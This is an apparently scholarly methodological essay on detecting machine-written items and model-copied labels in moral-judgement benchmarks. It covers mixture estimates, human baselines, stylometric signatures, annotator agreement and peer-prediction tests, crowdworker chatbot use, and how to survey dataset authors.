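Errors in the assumed human rate distort the estimate most when the true machine-written share is low. If people wrote an entire dataset and used the word in 5% of items, an auditor who assumed a human rate of 2% and a machine rate of 20% would estimate a machine-written share of 17% (0.03/0.18).

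*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) found errors of this size in scientific abstracts. Wu and Yao sampled up to 2,000 papers from 2020 for each of 234 combinations of country and field, and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the abstracts to create a machine corpus. They then ran the mixture estimate on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the true share should have been close to zero. With one baseline for all papers, the estimate averaged 0.044. By country, it was at most about 0.01 for Russia and 0.09 for the United States. By field, it was below 0.01 in mathematics and physics, and 0.17 in economics and management.

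To test whether these differences were random noise, Wu and Yao shuffled the country and field labels. The estimates then clustered around 0.035. When they instead gave each group its own baseline, the average stayed about the same, but the standard deviation between groups fell from 0.052 to 0.016. For papers from 2025, the common baseline gave higher estimates of machine use than the separate baselines did in English-speaking countries, and lower estimates in Russia, Brazil and Japan.

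Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, found the same pattern in biomedical papers. Before ChatGPT, their estimates were 0.057 for English-speaking countries and 0.038 for others. So here the bias can favour writers from non-English-speaking countries, whereas some detectors wrongly flag second-language writers more often. Zheng and colleagues treat 0.05 as the normal estimate for papers written without a model.

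Moral scenarios need their own baselines because their vocabulary differs from that of papers and reviews. The 100 adjectives that most strongly suggested machine writing in the peer reviews Liang and colleagues studied include "admirable", "laudable", "thoughtful" and "prudent". Such praise may well suggest ChatGPT in a peer review, but a human-written set of items about virtues could look largely machine-written simply because of its subject. Auditors should therefore remove words that name the values or situations under test, just as Liang and colleagues removed technical terms.

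One baseline for all moral items probably isn't enough either, because crowdworkers' one-line statements, Reddit posts and vignettes from psychology papers use quite different language. But word rates from small reference groups are noisy. A word with a true rate of 2% would appear about four times in 200 human items, but could easily appear twice or eight times. Wu and Yao restricted their main comparison to groups with more than 2,000 test papers because the results for smaller groups were noisier.

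An auditor can measure the baseline error by leaving out one human dataset at a time, building the human corpus from the rest, and running the estimate on the one left out. Every result should be close to zero. If the results run from 1% to 15%, an estimate of 12% for a new dataset is no evidence of machine writing. An estimate of 60% would still be strong evidence, as long as the new dataset is the same kind of text as the human datasets.

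### Lower bounds from excess words

Auditors can also get a minimum share without a machine corpus. Since a word can't appear in more than 100% of machine-written texts, replacing $q$ with 1 in the one-word formula gives

$$\alpha \ge \frac{f - p}{1 - p}$$

Holzwarth and colleagues illustrate this with the word "these". They projected from its use in biomedical abstracts between 2018 and 2022 that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained it if nobody had used a model. The actual figure was 50%, an excess of 17 percentage points. The formula divides this excess by the 67% of abstracts projected not to contain the word, which raises the minimum share from 17% to 25%.

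Combining words can give a higher minimum. Here $f$ is the fraction of texts that contain at least one word from a list. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) compared two lists with no words in common. A list of rare words gave an excess of 11.1 percentage points for 2024, and a list of ten common words gave 11.0. The close match is good evidence that the excess was real, though both lists could still miss many machine-written abstracts.

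Holzwarth and colleagues tried lists of different lengths, drawn from 379 marker words, and used the highest stable minimum as their estimate. For abstracts in December 2025, the estimate was 68%, while a list of the 200 rarest words gave 11%. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true share. The method works because nearly every long machine-written text contains at least one word from a long list.

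Moral items are usually too short for that. In the earlier example, the word appears in 11% of items against a human rate of 2%, so the minimum is only 9%, although the true share is 50%. Choosing the highest of several results also tends to overestimate the share in a small dataset, because that result is often high by luck. An auditor should choose the word list using one half of the items and calculate the minimum on the other.

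Projecting from earlier years is another obstacle, since moral benchmarks don't appear as a steady series of similar texts. Forum posts are an exception, so an auditor could compare word frequencies in a dataset of recent Reddit dilemmas with those in posts from the same forum before 2023.

### Building a matched reference pair

The human and machine corpora should differ only in who wrote them. Otherwise the method may measure a difference in topic or format.

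Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, show how to build such a pair. They made machine versions of two human-written reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo worked from the same Wikipedia passages and guidelines as the human writers, so differences in topic would have little effect on a comparison of the two versions.

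The crowdworkers' instructions worked poorly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues wrote new ones. GPT-4 Turbo produced eight questions for each passage, and the team kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. In their own review, 73% of the final CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions met the guidelines. This kind of work is risky for an audit of style because every change to the prompt or the checks also changes the wording of the questions. If the dataset makers' prompt isn't available, auditors should use several prompts.

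Gill and colleagues compared quality and difficulty rather than style. In their user study, language-processing researchers generally preferred the machine-written edits of passages to the human ones, apparently because they were simpler. But the human versions were harder for models. A matched pair can therefore also help show what a benchmark loses when a model writes it.

For moral items, an auditor could reduce each human scenario to a short outline and have a model write a new scenario from it, as Liang and colleagues did with reviews. Rephrasing the human text, as Wu and Yao did, is simpler but keeps more of the original wording. If the dataset's makers had a model write scenarios from scratch, a rephrased corpus would probably understate how often the model uses its characteristic words. In the one-word example, measuring a machine rate of 15% instead of the true 20% would raise the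 estimated machine-written share from 50% to 69%.

### Signatures of style

A *stylometric signature* is a measurable pattern of wording, structure or naming that indicates a text's source. Word frequencies are the best-studied kind in this literature, but an auditor can also count other features of moral scenarios.

| Signature | Measure | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | Fraction of items that contain each word | The topic |
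| Recurring names | Chance that two random items share a character's name | Instructions to use common names |
| Recurring openings | Fraction of items whose first five words also open another item | A template |
| Parallel endings | Fraction of items that end with two options in the same grammatical form | A required two-choice format |
| Uniform length | Standard deviation of the word count, divided by its mean | A word limit |
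| Low variety | Average similarity between pairs of items | A narrow subject |

These measures mean little without a human comparison set in the same format. For *Right vs. Right*, Yuan and colleagues used a prompt that specified two actions per dilemma, so people following the same instructions would also have written paired options. Similarly, the prompt for *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* specified generic names. The human set also needs to be the same size as the dataset being audited, since a larger set will contain more repeated openings by chance.

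For words that models favour, researchers often compare the odds of the word appearing in human and machine text. In the abstracts Wu and Yao studied, the odds for "notably" were about 60 times higher after GPT-4o-mini rephrased the text. Liang and colleagues found that "meticulous" became about 35 times more frequent in ICLR reviews in 2024, and "commendable" about 10 times more frequent. Common words such as "these" can also be markers.

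Liang and colleagues also studied how machine use relates to variety among reviews. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaged the embeddings of each paper's reviews. They compared the reviews closest to their paper's average with those farthest from it. At ICLR 2024, the estimated machine share was 13.1% for the closest reviews and 7.2% for the farthest. Three other conferences showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that machine text is more uniform, but it's only a correlation. Reviewers who write generic reviews may also be more likely to use ChatGPT.

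The one-word formula also works for signatures that an item either has or lacks. If 10% of human items, 70% of machine items and 40% of the target items have parallel endings, the estimated share is 50%. The formula doesn't work for measures based on pairs of items. Suppose two machine-written items share a name 5% of the time, and other pairs almost never do. In a dataset that is half machine-written, only a quarter of the pairs consist of two machine-written items, so the rate is about 1.25%, not the 2.5% that the formula would imply. For these measures, auditors can instead mix the reference corpora in different proportions and find the mixture that best matches the dataset.

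A single template can also produce recurring openings, parallel endings and uniform length, so finding all three signatures may amount to only one piece of evidence.

### Identifying the generating model

Knowing which model wrote a dataset helps an auditor choose the right machine corpus. It also shows whether a benchmark is testing a model on its own writing. The mixture estimate extends naturally to several candidate models, each with its own corpus $Q_k$ and share $\alpha_k$:

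$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(\alpha_0 P(x_i) + \sum_k \alpha_k Q_k(x_i)\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the human share, and all the shares add up to 1. An invented example with two words shows how this works.

| | Human | Model A | Model B | Target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2% | 20% | 4% | 7.8% |
| Word 2 | 3% | 5% | 25% | 8.0% |

The only shares that produce both target rates are 30% for model A, 20% for model B and 50% for people. An auditor who considered only model A and word 1 would estimate the machine-written share at 32%, missing most of model B's contribution. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted text from Claude and Gemini because their machine corpus came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

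Related models are harder to separate. When Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the reference for text written by GPT-4, the estimate was off by only about five points, so the two models' adjectives must overlap a good deal. The estimated overall share is therefore fairly robust to choosing the wrong model from the same family, but adjectives alone may not reveal which of the two wrote a dataset. They also built separate estimators for Llama 2 and Claude 2.1. Each recovered known shares of its own model's text to within 4.2 points, but this doesn't test whether the method can tell models apart.

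*Right vs. Right* would make a good test set for moral items because GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both wrote dilemmas for the same domains and value pairs. An auditor could estimate each model's word rates from some domains, then try to identify which model wrote each dilemma in the rest. Splitting the data by whole domain matters because shared plots could otherwise make the test too easy. A good result would apply only to the candidate models, since the method will assign text from any other source to the closest match among them.

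### Human text that looks machine-written

People repeat themselves too. Gill and colleagues note that crowdworkers who want to maximize their hourly pay reuse the same patterns. If a dataset's files contain worker IDs, an auditor can check whether one worker or many produced the repetition. Repetition within one worker's items could come from personal habit or a chatbot, while repetition across many workers suggests a shared source, such as an example in the instructions or the same chatbot.

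**House style.** A small research team that writes 300 vignettes will probably use similar sentences, lengths and names throughout. Editors can also make items by many writers look alike. The best comparison is earlier work by the same team, from before 2020 if possible. If the team's style hasn't changed since then, that style is weak evidence of machine writing.

A machine-translated story may be worded differently from one a model wrote from scratch. For a dataset like HistoiresMorales, the machine corpus should therefore contain machine translations of similar stories, and the human corpus should contain human translations. English word lists don't work on French text, and machine-translating the French into English first would add another model's word choices.

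Human writing has changed since ChatGPT came out. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have started to copy models' vocabulary in speech, and that some writers avoid words known as signs of machine writing. They think both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of direct machine editing, but they don't know which of the two is stronger. If people copy models' words, a baseline from 2020 will understate how often people used those words in 2025, so the estimated machine-written share will be too high. Avoidance has the opposite effect. More recent human text would give a better baseline, but only if the auditor knows that no model helped to write it, for example because people wrote it under supervision.

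## Testing labels, and finding machine text in data described as human

Detectors and word counts need text, which a label such as "wrong" or "4 out of 5" doesn't provide. If a person and a model both label a theft "wrong", the two records are identical, so an auditor can only look for patterns across many labels or for traces of how the annotators worked, such as response times and written reasons. Honest human annotators can produce all of these signs too, so the auditor also has to estimate how often they do.

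### Agreement with a model's answers

The simplest test is to have a model label the same items and count the matches. Let $A$ be the fraction of the dataset's labels that match the model, $b$ the fraction that would match if people had made every label themselves, and $c$ the fraction that annotators copied from the model. Copied labels always match, so

$$A = c + (1-c)\,b \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = \frac{A-b}{1-b}$$

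If annotators match a model on 80% of items and uncontaminated annotators match it on 70%, the implied share of copied labels is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 33%. The table shows how much this depends on the assumed 70%. The last column is for annotators who used a different model or prompt, so their copied labels match the auditor's model only 90% of the time and the denominator becomes 0.90 − $b$.

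| Assumed human match rate | Copied share, copies always match | Copied share, copies match 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 67% |
| 65% | 43% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling error widens the range further. With 1,000 labels under study and a 70% baseline estimated from 200 reference labels, the 95% interval for the 33% estimate is about 17% to 50%.

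Careful human labels can also match a model's labels at a high rate. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three human coders (themselves) the same instructions for 14 political science tasks, including spotting moral rhetoric. All the models except the oldest agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and these models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

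The baseline therefore has to come from items of similar difficulty, labelled under similar instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and their agreement with most of the recent models rose too. An auditor who took the baseline from a dataset with vague instructions could mistake the effect of clearer instructions for evidence that coders were copying labels from a model.

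Filtering has the same effect. Averaged over the 13 models and the seven more reliable tasks, models agreed with a coder on about 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% where they didn't. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's initial items are ambiguous, and its makers drop them. The expected match rate rises from 83% to 89%. An auditor who used the unfiltered baseline would conclude that annotators had copied 34% of the labels, even if they had copied none. Since ETHICS kept many of its examples only if at least four of five workers agreed, its labels need a baseline filtered the same way.

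Researchers can also cause high agreement by showing annotators a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations, with five workers per quote. When workers saw no suggestions, a majority agreed with GPT-4 on 40% of the themes it had chosen. When the interface showed GPT-4's choices, the figure was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines how many of the correct labels it found with how many of its labels were correct, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers used the assisted labels as the reference. These workers were doing what the researchers had asked, so an auditor can't tell open assistance from secret copying by the match rate alone.

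*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers who try several models and prompt wordings can produce almost any statistical result from model-made labels. Similarly, an auditor who tries 20 models and reports the best match will probably find one that looks suspicious, so auditors should choose the model and prompt in advance.

Items on which the model gives an unusual answer provide better evidence. If other models and the reference annotators nearly all call an act acceptable but the model calls it wrong, honest annotators should rarely agree with it. Clear instructions or easy cases can't easily explain repeated matches with the model on such items.

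### Disagreement among annotators

Annotators who copy from the same model will agree with each other, so one might expect a contaminated dataset to show unusually little disagreement. The effect is surprisingly small unless copying is widespread. If $d_{hh}$ is how often two honest annotators disagree and $d_{hm}$ how often an honest annotator disagrees with the model, then two randomly chosen labels for the same item disagree at the rate

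$$D = (1-c)^2\,d_{hh} + 2c(1-c)\,d_{hm}$$

If $d_{hm}$ is 30%, as in the example above, and $d_{hh}$ is 25%, copying a third of the labels lowers disagreement only from 25% to 24.4%, because pairs with one copied label disagree slightly more often than pairs with none. With 80% copied, disagreement is still about 11%.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a model and measured how much the group's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, changed. For film ratings from MovieLens, the change was small enough to count as equivalent (p = 0.004). For truth ratings of political statements from PolitiFact, they couldn't establish equivalence (p = 0.155), which doesn't prove that the model stood out. On a subjective task, then, one annotator who copies every label from a model may barely change alpha.

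Very low disagreement still needs an explanation, but the cause may be honest. The items may be easy, the makers may have removed disputed cases, or the annotators may have discussed their answers. Agreement can also rise sharply when annotators see suggestions. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, suggestions raised the share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers applied from 8% to as much as 38%.

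An auditor needs the individual votes to measure any of this, but some dataset makers publish only the final label. They may have done so to protect annotators' privacy or keep the files simple, or because they hired one annotator per item, so missing votes are not evidence of machine labelling. Without them, the auditor has only the overall match rate, which is the least informative test.

### Patterns in sets of ratings

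More detailed ratings are easier to trace to a person or a model. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained a detector on judgements known to come from people or from models. The detector uses the scores and the rated text, but no written comments. Features such as length, complexity and confident wording affect models' scores somewhat differently from people's, and the detector relies on that difference.

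Given four judgements by the same judge, the detector reached F1 scores of 97% or more on two datasets where each judgement had several scores, such as the soundness and novelty of a paper. On two datasets with a single score per judgement, it reached between 68% and 85%. Three results suggest that it would struggle with typical moral labels:

- With only one of the five scores for each paper, F1 fell from 97% to 72%.
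- Merging a seven-point preference scale into fewer categories lowered it from 73% to 58%.
- When the machine judgements came from a mixture of models, it fell on one dataset from almost 100% to 67%.

On the preference data, F1 rose from 64% for single judgements to 85% for groups of 16, so an auditor should test all of an annotator's judgements as a group. None of the four datasets was about morality. The method looks most promising for benchmarks that rate each scenario on several values, and least promising for those with a single right-or-wrong label. People who favour long or polished answers could also resemble a model on these features, so the human training data should come from the same kind of annotators as the labels being tested.

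### Peer-prediction tests

Peer prediction scores annotators by how well their answers predict those of others, without any correct answers to compare them with. Older versions fail when annotators copy from the same source, because copiers predict each other perfectly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, corrected for this by holding the model's answer fixed. For labels with two options, the test works as follows:

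1. Have a model label the items, and group them by its answer.
2. Within each group, measure how often an annotator agrees with a randomly chosen peer about the same item.
3. Subtract how often the annotator's answer to one item agrees with the peer's answer to a different item in that group.
4. Average the results, weighting each group by its size.

Writing $Z$ for the model's answer, the score is

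$$S = \sum_k P(Z=k)\,\bigl[P(\text{agree, same item}\mid Z=k) - P(\text{agree, different items}\mid Z=k)\bigr]$$

Suppose honest annotators call 70% of the items that the model calls "wrong" by the same label, and agree with each other on 80% of them. Two honest annotators judging different items would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so an honest annotator scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. An annotator who copies the model answers "wrong" every time. This copier agrees with an honest peer 70% of the time, whether they judge the same item or different ones, and so scores 0. Two copiers agree 100% of the time in both cases and also score 0.

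Without the grouping, copiers would score higher than honest annotators. Suppose the model labels half of all items "wrong" and the honest annotators' figures are symmetrical for the other half. Two copiers would then score 0.5 (1 − 0.5), and two honest annotators would score 0.3 (0.8 − 0.5).

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on social media comments that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced up to 20% of the annotators with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, and others with simulated careless clickers. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen simulated cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

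| Labels | Model's answer held fixed | Without this step |
|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Offensiveness | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Toxicity | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Preference between answers | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Holding the model's answer fixed made a large difference only for preferences. On the three comment datasets, which are closer to moral judgement, the older method was nearly as good on average, though it got worse as copiers became more common. Having the model label half the items was usually enough to beat the older method.

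These results come from simulated cheaters who copied every answer. Real annotators may copy only the hard items or switch between models. The test also depends on guessing the right model, because one model's answers only partly account for those copied from another. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each annotator against every candidate model and keeping the lowest score.

A low score doesn't prove copying either. Someone who clicks at random also scores about 0, although that person would match the model much less often than a copier. The method assumes that annotators are alike, which is doubtful for moral questions. A thoughtful person with unusual moral views may predict other people's answers badly and look like a cheat.

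The method could also become less useful as models improve, because it rewards agreement between annotators that the model's answers don't explain. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small models, and found some of this agreement with all of them. If newer models match human judgement as closely as Nakamura and colleagues found, there may be less of it, and honest annotators' scores would move towards those of annotators who copy the model.

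### Response times and written reasons

The evidence doesn't support treating fast responses as a sign of chatbot use, even though workers would presumably use a chatbot to save time. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded how people filled in a survey about drones and privacy. Suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Schroeder and colleagues' workers didn't speed up either when they saw suggestions. Implausibly fast answers show that nobody read the item properly, but careless clicking produces them too. Slow answers can come from a chatbot, a break or a difficult dilemma.

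Copying text and switching browser tabs are more direct evidence of model use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer into every open question, or who admitted using a model. Tab switching alone wrongly flagged many people and missed many others. The copying test is weaker for moral labels, because an annotator who clicks a label such as "wrong" has nothing to paste, and one who photographs or screenshots the item doesn't need to copy it.

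Some datasets include a written reason for each label. Auditors can run detectors on these reasons, count their words, and compare them with one another. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected machine-written answers had a median length of 31 words, against 12 for the others, and they covered more themes and were more alike. People can produce the same features by writing carefully or following a sample answer in the instructions, and those who write in a second language may use a chatbot only to correct their grammar.

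Even when a model certainly wrote the reason for a label, a person may have chosen the label. Xu and Malkin used a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood the survey. The chatbots they tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Many of the suspected users may have had a model do the writing but chosen the multiple-choice answers themselves, without much care. A moral dataset could therefore pair machine-written reasons with careless human labels.

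Of the 46 people flagged in the main surveys, 41 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), while nearly all of the people who were not flagged came from Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research. In all these comparisons, some of the differences between suspected users and the rest may therefore be differences between the two platforms.

### How often crowdworkers use models

Veselovsky and colleagues published an early and much-cited estimate of language model use among crowd workers in 2023. As Xu and Malkin describe it, the team gave MTurk workers a text-summarization task, logged their keystrokes and ran a classifier on the results. The team estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots summarize quickly and well, so the figure is not a good guide to how many workers would copy a moral judgement from one.

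Xu and Malkin's data, from July and August 2025, show how much the platform matters.

| Survey | People | Flagged for model use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |

Nobody knows which of these people really used a model, and the groups are small. The 95% interval for the 8% on Prolific runs from about 2% to 19%. The MTurk figure includes people who said they had used a model, and some of them may have been clicking at random. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have filled in the survey many times. Still, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

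Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced the estimated rate of model use to at least 27.5%, but 29% of the answers were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. So a lower rate of model use doesn't guarantee careful human judgement.

These figures apply to workers who had to write something. Labels are probably at less risk than items on the same platform, because writing a new moral dilemma takes several minutes and clicking "acceptable" takes a second, so workers have less reason to use a chatbot for labels. Browser agents remove much of this difference because they can fill in a whole page by themselves. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in 2025, before such agents were widely available. When they tested several agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to take the survey, so an explicit question may detect them.

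Common quality checks can increase the share of machine-made labels. Nakamura and colleagues also hired 165 crowdworkers, whose labels agreed with the three coders' labels much less than the recent models' labels did. If a dataset's makers keep only workers who match expert answers, they may favour those who copy from a good model.

The best evidence that people made the labels comes from safeguards during collection, which are more informative than any test an auditor can run on the finished labels. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, told annotators not to use AI, blocked browser-based agents, flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post, and discarded the flagged annotations. These steps can't stop an annotator from using AI on a second device. For data collected since late 2022, an auditor should record the platform, the dates and the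 safeguards. OffTheRails is one such dataset, since its participants judged stories written by GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

### Reddit posts written with a model

Reddit supplies moral benchmarks with both realistic conflicts and labels, which come from its users' votes. If someone posts a story that a chatbot wrote, the item is machine-written even though people voted on it.

The most reused collections, ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, date from 2020, before this problem arose. Their text is safe in later benchmarks too, unless a model has rewritten it. Benchmarks with posts from December 2022 onwards need checking, and the date of each post matters more than the date of the paper.

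A rate measured across all of Reddit wouldn't help much here, because forums differ in what people post and why. On a forum for personal conflicts, some people may use a chatbot to invent a story that attracts attention, while others use one to tidy up a true story. Both posts count as machine-written, but only the second describes a real conflict. To estimate the share, auditors can run the word-use comparison against older posts from the same forum and also use a detector, since these posts are often several paragraphs long.

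The estimate should cover the posts in the benchmark, because selection can change the share that is machine-written. Suppose models wrote 5% of a forum's posts, and dataset makers keep only posts with many votes and a clear verdict. If machine-written posts are twice as likely to meet those conditions, they make up 9.5% of the benchmark (0.10/1.05).

### When only a trained model is public

Companies and research groups sometimes withhold their data but release a model trained on it, such as a classifier that predicts whether people would find an act acceptable. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an auditor can tell from such a model that its training data included machine-written text.

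Their simplest method uses a classifier's confidence. A classifier trained on machine-written text learns the patterns in that text, so it should be more confident about new machine-written examples than a classifier trained only on human text. The auditor first trains two sets of reference classifiers for the same task, one on human data alone and one on data that include machine-written examples. The auditor then runs a set of test texts through these classifiers and finds the average confidence that best separates the two sets. Finally, the auditor runs the same texts through the released classifier and checks whether its average confidence is above or below that threshold.

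Wu and colleagues tried this on film reviews, news topics and spam. With 200 test texts and no access to the classifier's internals, the method was right 86.8% of the time on average. Its flags are less reliable when machine-written training data are uncommon. If 20% of released classifiers had used such data, and the method erred equally often in both directions, only 62% of the classifiers it flagged would actually have used such data.

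The result may carry over to moral classifiers trained on machine-written scenarios, but none of the three tasks involved moral judgement. People often disagree about a moral dilemma, whereas a film review usually makes clear whether the reviewer liked the film. Whoever wrote the items, a classifier tends to be less confident if it was trained on disputed labels and more confident if it was trained only on clear-cut cases. The reference classifiers would therefore need training data with the same amount of disagreement.

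Machine-made labels on human-written text are harder to detect, because the method looks for signs that a classifier was trained on machine-written text, and a classifier trained on Reddit posts that GPT-4 labelled would not have been. The method also gives only a yes-or-no result, not an estimate of the machine-made share, and Wu and colleagues tested it only on small models fine-tuned for one task. A useful first trial would be to train some classifiers on ETHICS and others on a version rewritten by a model, then check whether the method can distinguish the two groups.

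## Asking the authors

When authors write "we constructed 500 dilemmas" and their files contain no prompts, asking them may be the only way to find out whether a model wrote the dilemmas. Most authors don't reply, so auditors need to plan for getting no answer.

### When to write, and to whom

Auditors should email authors after coding the papers, when they know what each paper leaves open. They should start with the datasets coded "not stated", then send the same email about a random sample of the others, because some datasets coded "human" will contain undisclosed machine text. If they asked only about suspicious-looking datasets, they would learn nothing about the rest. In an audit of a few dozen datasets, they can email everyone.

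It also helps to write soon after publication. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, asked for details of the human evaluations in 116 language-technology papers. Among authors who replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had moved on, usually from a graduate student position, and the files were gone. The student who built a dataset knows the most about it but is the hardest to reach, so the email should also go to a senior author. Posting the question in the dataset's public code repository may reach whoever maintains the files now, but the author can't answer in confidence there.

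### Questions that records can answer

"Did you use AI?" is a poor question, because an author may not count paraphrasing or suggested labels as use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites uncertainty among researchers in human–computer interaction about when and how to disclose a model's help. Even open disclosures can be vague. The paper on *AnesSuite* (2025), a set of anaesthesiology benchmarks, mentions using models "in the process of dataset construction, evaluation, training and so on". A reply in those words would not tell the auditor whether a model wrote the questions, the answers or neither.

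The questions below ask for facts that a dataset's makers can look up.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Did a language model write, rewrite, extend or translate any items? Which model and version, and in which months? | Generation scripts, usage logs, invoices |
| How many of the items contain its wording? | Raw outputs, or a source column in the data |
| Did a model assign labels, or suggest them to annotators? Which model, and for how many items? | Labelling scripts, the annotators' interface |
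| Who checked the model's items or labels? How many did they check, what did they see, and how many did they change? | Files from before and after the check |
| Who wrote or labelled the rest, on which platform and dates, and what did you tell them about AI tools? | Task instructions, platform records |
| Do the prompts and raw outputs survive, and can you send them? | Project folders, backups |

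Authors should be able to answer "don't know" and should mark whether each answer comes from records or from memory. Auditors should ask their questions before showing their own coding, because people tend to accept suggestions, as annotators did with GPT-4's in a study by Schroeder and colleagues. After the authors answer, auditors can send them the completed entry to correct.

Specific questions also expose loose wording. Some papers in Belz and colleagues' sample reported "expert annotators" who, on enquiry, turned out to be graduate students or colleagues. One email is rarely enough. Twenty authors sent Belz and colleagues useful material on 28 experiments, but the team had to ask further questions about 26 of them, usually over several rounds.

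### How many authors reply

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks dataset makers how they used models in a particular dataset. The closest is probably *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of published researchers run between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the respondents, 73% said they never used models to generate data. But the question was about general habits, most respondents worked outside computer science, and the researchers emailed 107,346 people and got 816 usable responses. Holzwarth and colleagues list surveys of researchers, but these are about using models to help with manuscripts.

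Personal requests about a specific paper work better than mass emails. After sending reminders, Belz and colleagues got replies for 45 of the 116 papers they asked about. Twenty authors sent enough to continue, 16 couldn't send the materials, eight exchanges stalled, and one paper turned out to be unsuitable.

The other evidence comes from requests for data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, wrote to biomedical researchers whose papers promised to share data. In 2005, Wicherts and others requested data from 141 psychology researchers (Wicherts and Bakker, 2012). Getting the result in the table took six months and more than 400 emails. *Are We Wasting a Good Crisis?* repeated the requests for psychology papers from 2012. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*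 includes requests for data from 119 trials whose papers had no data-sharing statement.

| Request | Papers | Any reply | Sent what was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of human evaluations | 116 | 39% | 17% |
| Biomedical data promised in print | 1,792 | 14% | 7% |
| Surgical trial data | 119 | 16% | 3% |
| Psychology data, 2005 request | 141 | Not given | 27% |
| Psychology data, papers from 2012 | 394 | Not given | 38% |

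The first row is the best guide, because Belz and colleagues worked in the same field and also asked how people had produced judgements. At their rates, an auditor who sent enquiries about 20 unclear datasets would get about eight replies, of which three or four would be reasonably complete. Answering six questions takes less work than preparing a data file, which should raise the reply rate, but some researchers may not reply because it is awkward to admit to undisclosed machine writing.

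### Putting bounds on the silence

Suppose an audit covers 100 datasets. The coders find machine-made content in 50, code 30 as human and can't classify 20. The auditor writes to the makers of those 20. Eight reply, and five say they used a model.

Let $N$ be the number of datasets, $M$ the number coded as containing machine-made content, $U$ the number unclear, $r$ the number of replies and $y$ the number of those that report a model. The lowest possible share assumes that none of the silent authors used a model, and the highest assumes that all of them did:

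$$\frac{M+y}{N} \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \frac{M+y+(U-r)}{N}$$

The share therefore lies between 55% (55/100) and 67% (67/100), compared with 50% to 70% before the emails. Each yes or no answer narrows the range by one percentage point.

The share is 62.5% if the repliers' rate, five in eight, also holds for the 12 silent authors, but they may differ from those who replied. Reiter, a co-author of the Belz study, thinks it plausible in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023) that authors who answer care more about their research. Psychology offers some evidence for this. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar examined 1,148 results in 49 papers and found that authors who were reluctant to share their data had weaker evidence and more apparent reporting errors, according to an abstract reproduced by Digital Scholarship, a bibliography site. If less careful authors are also more likely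 to leave a model out of their paper, the true share is above 62.5%.

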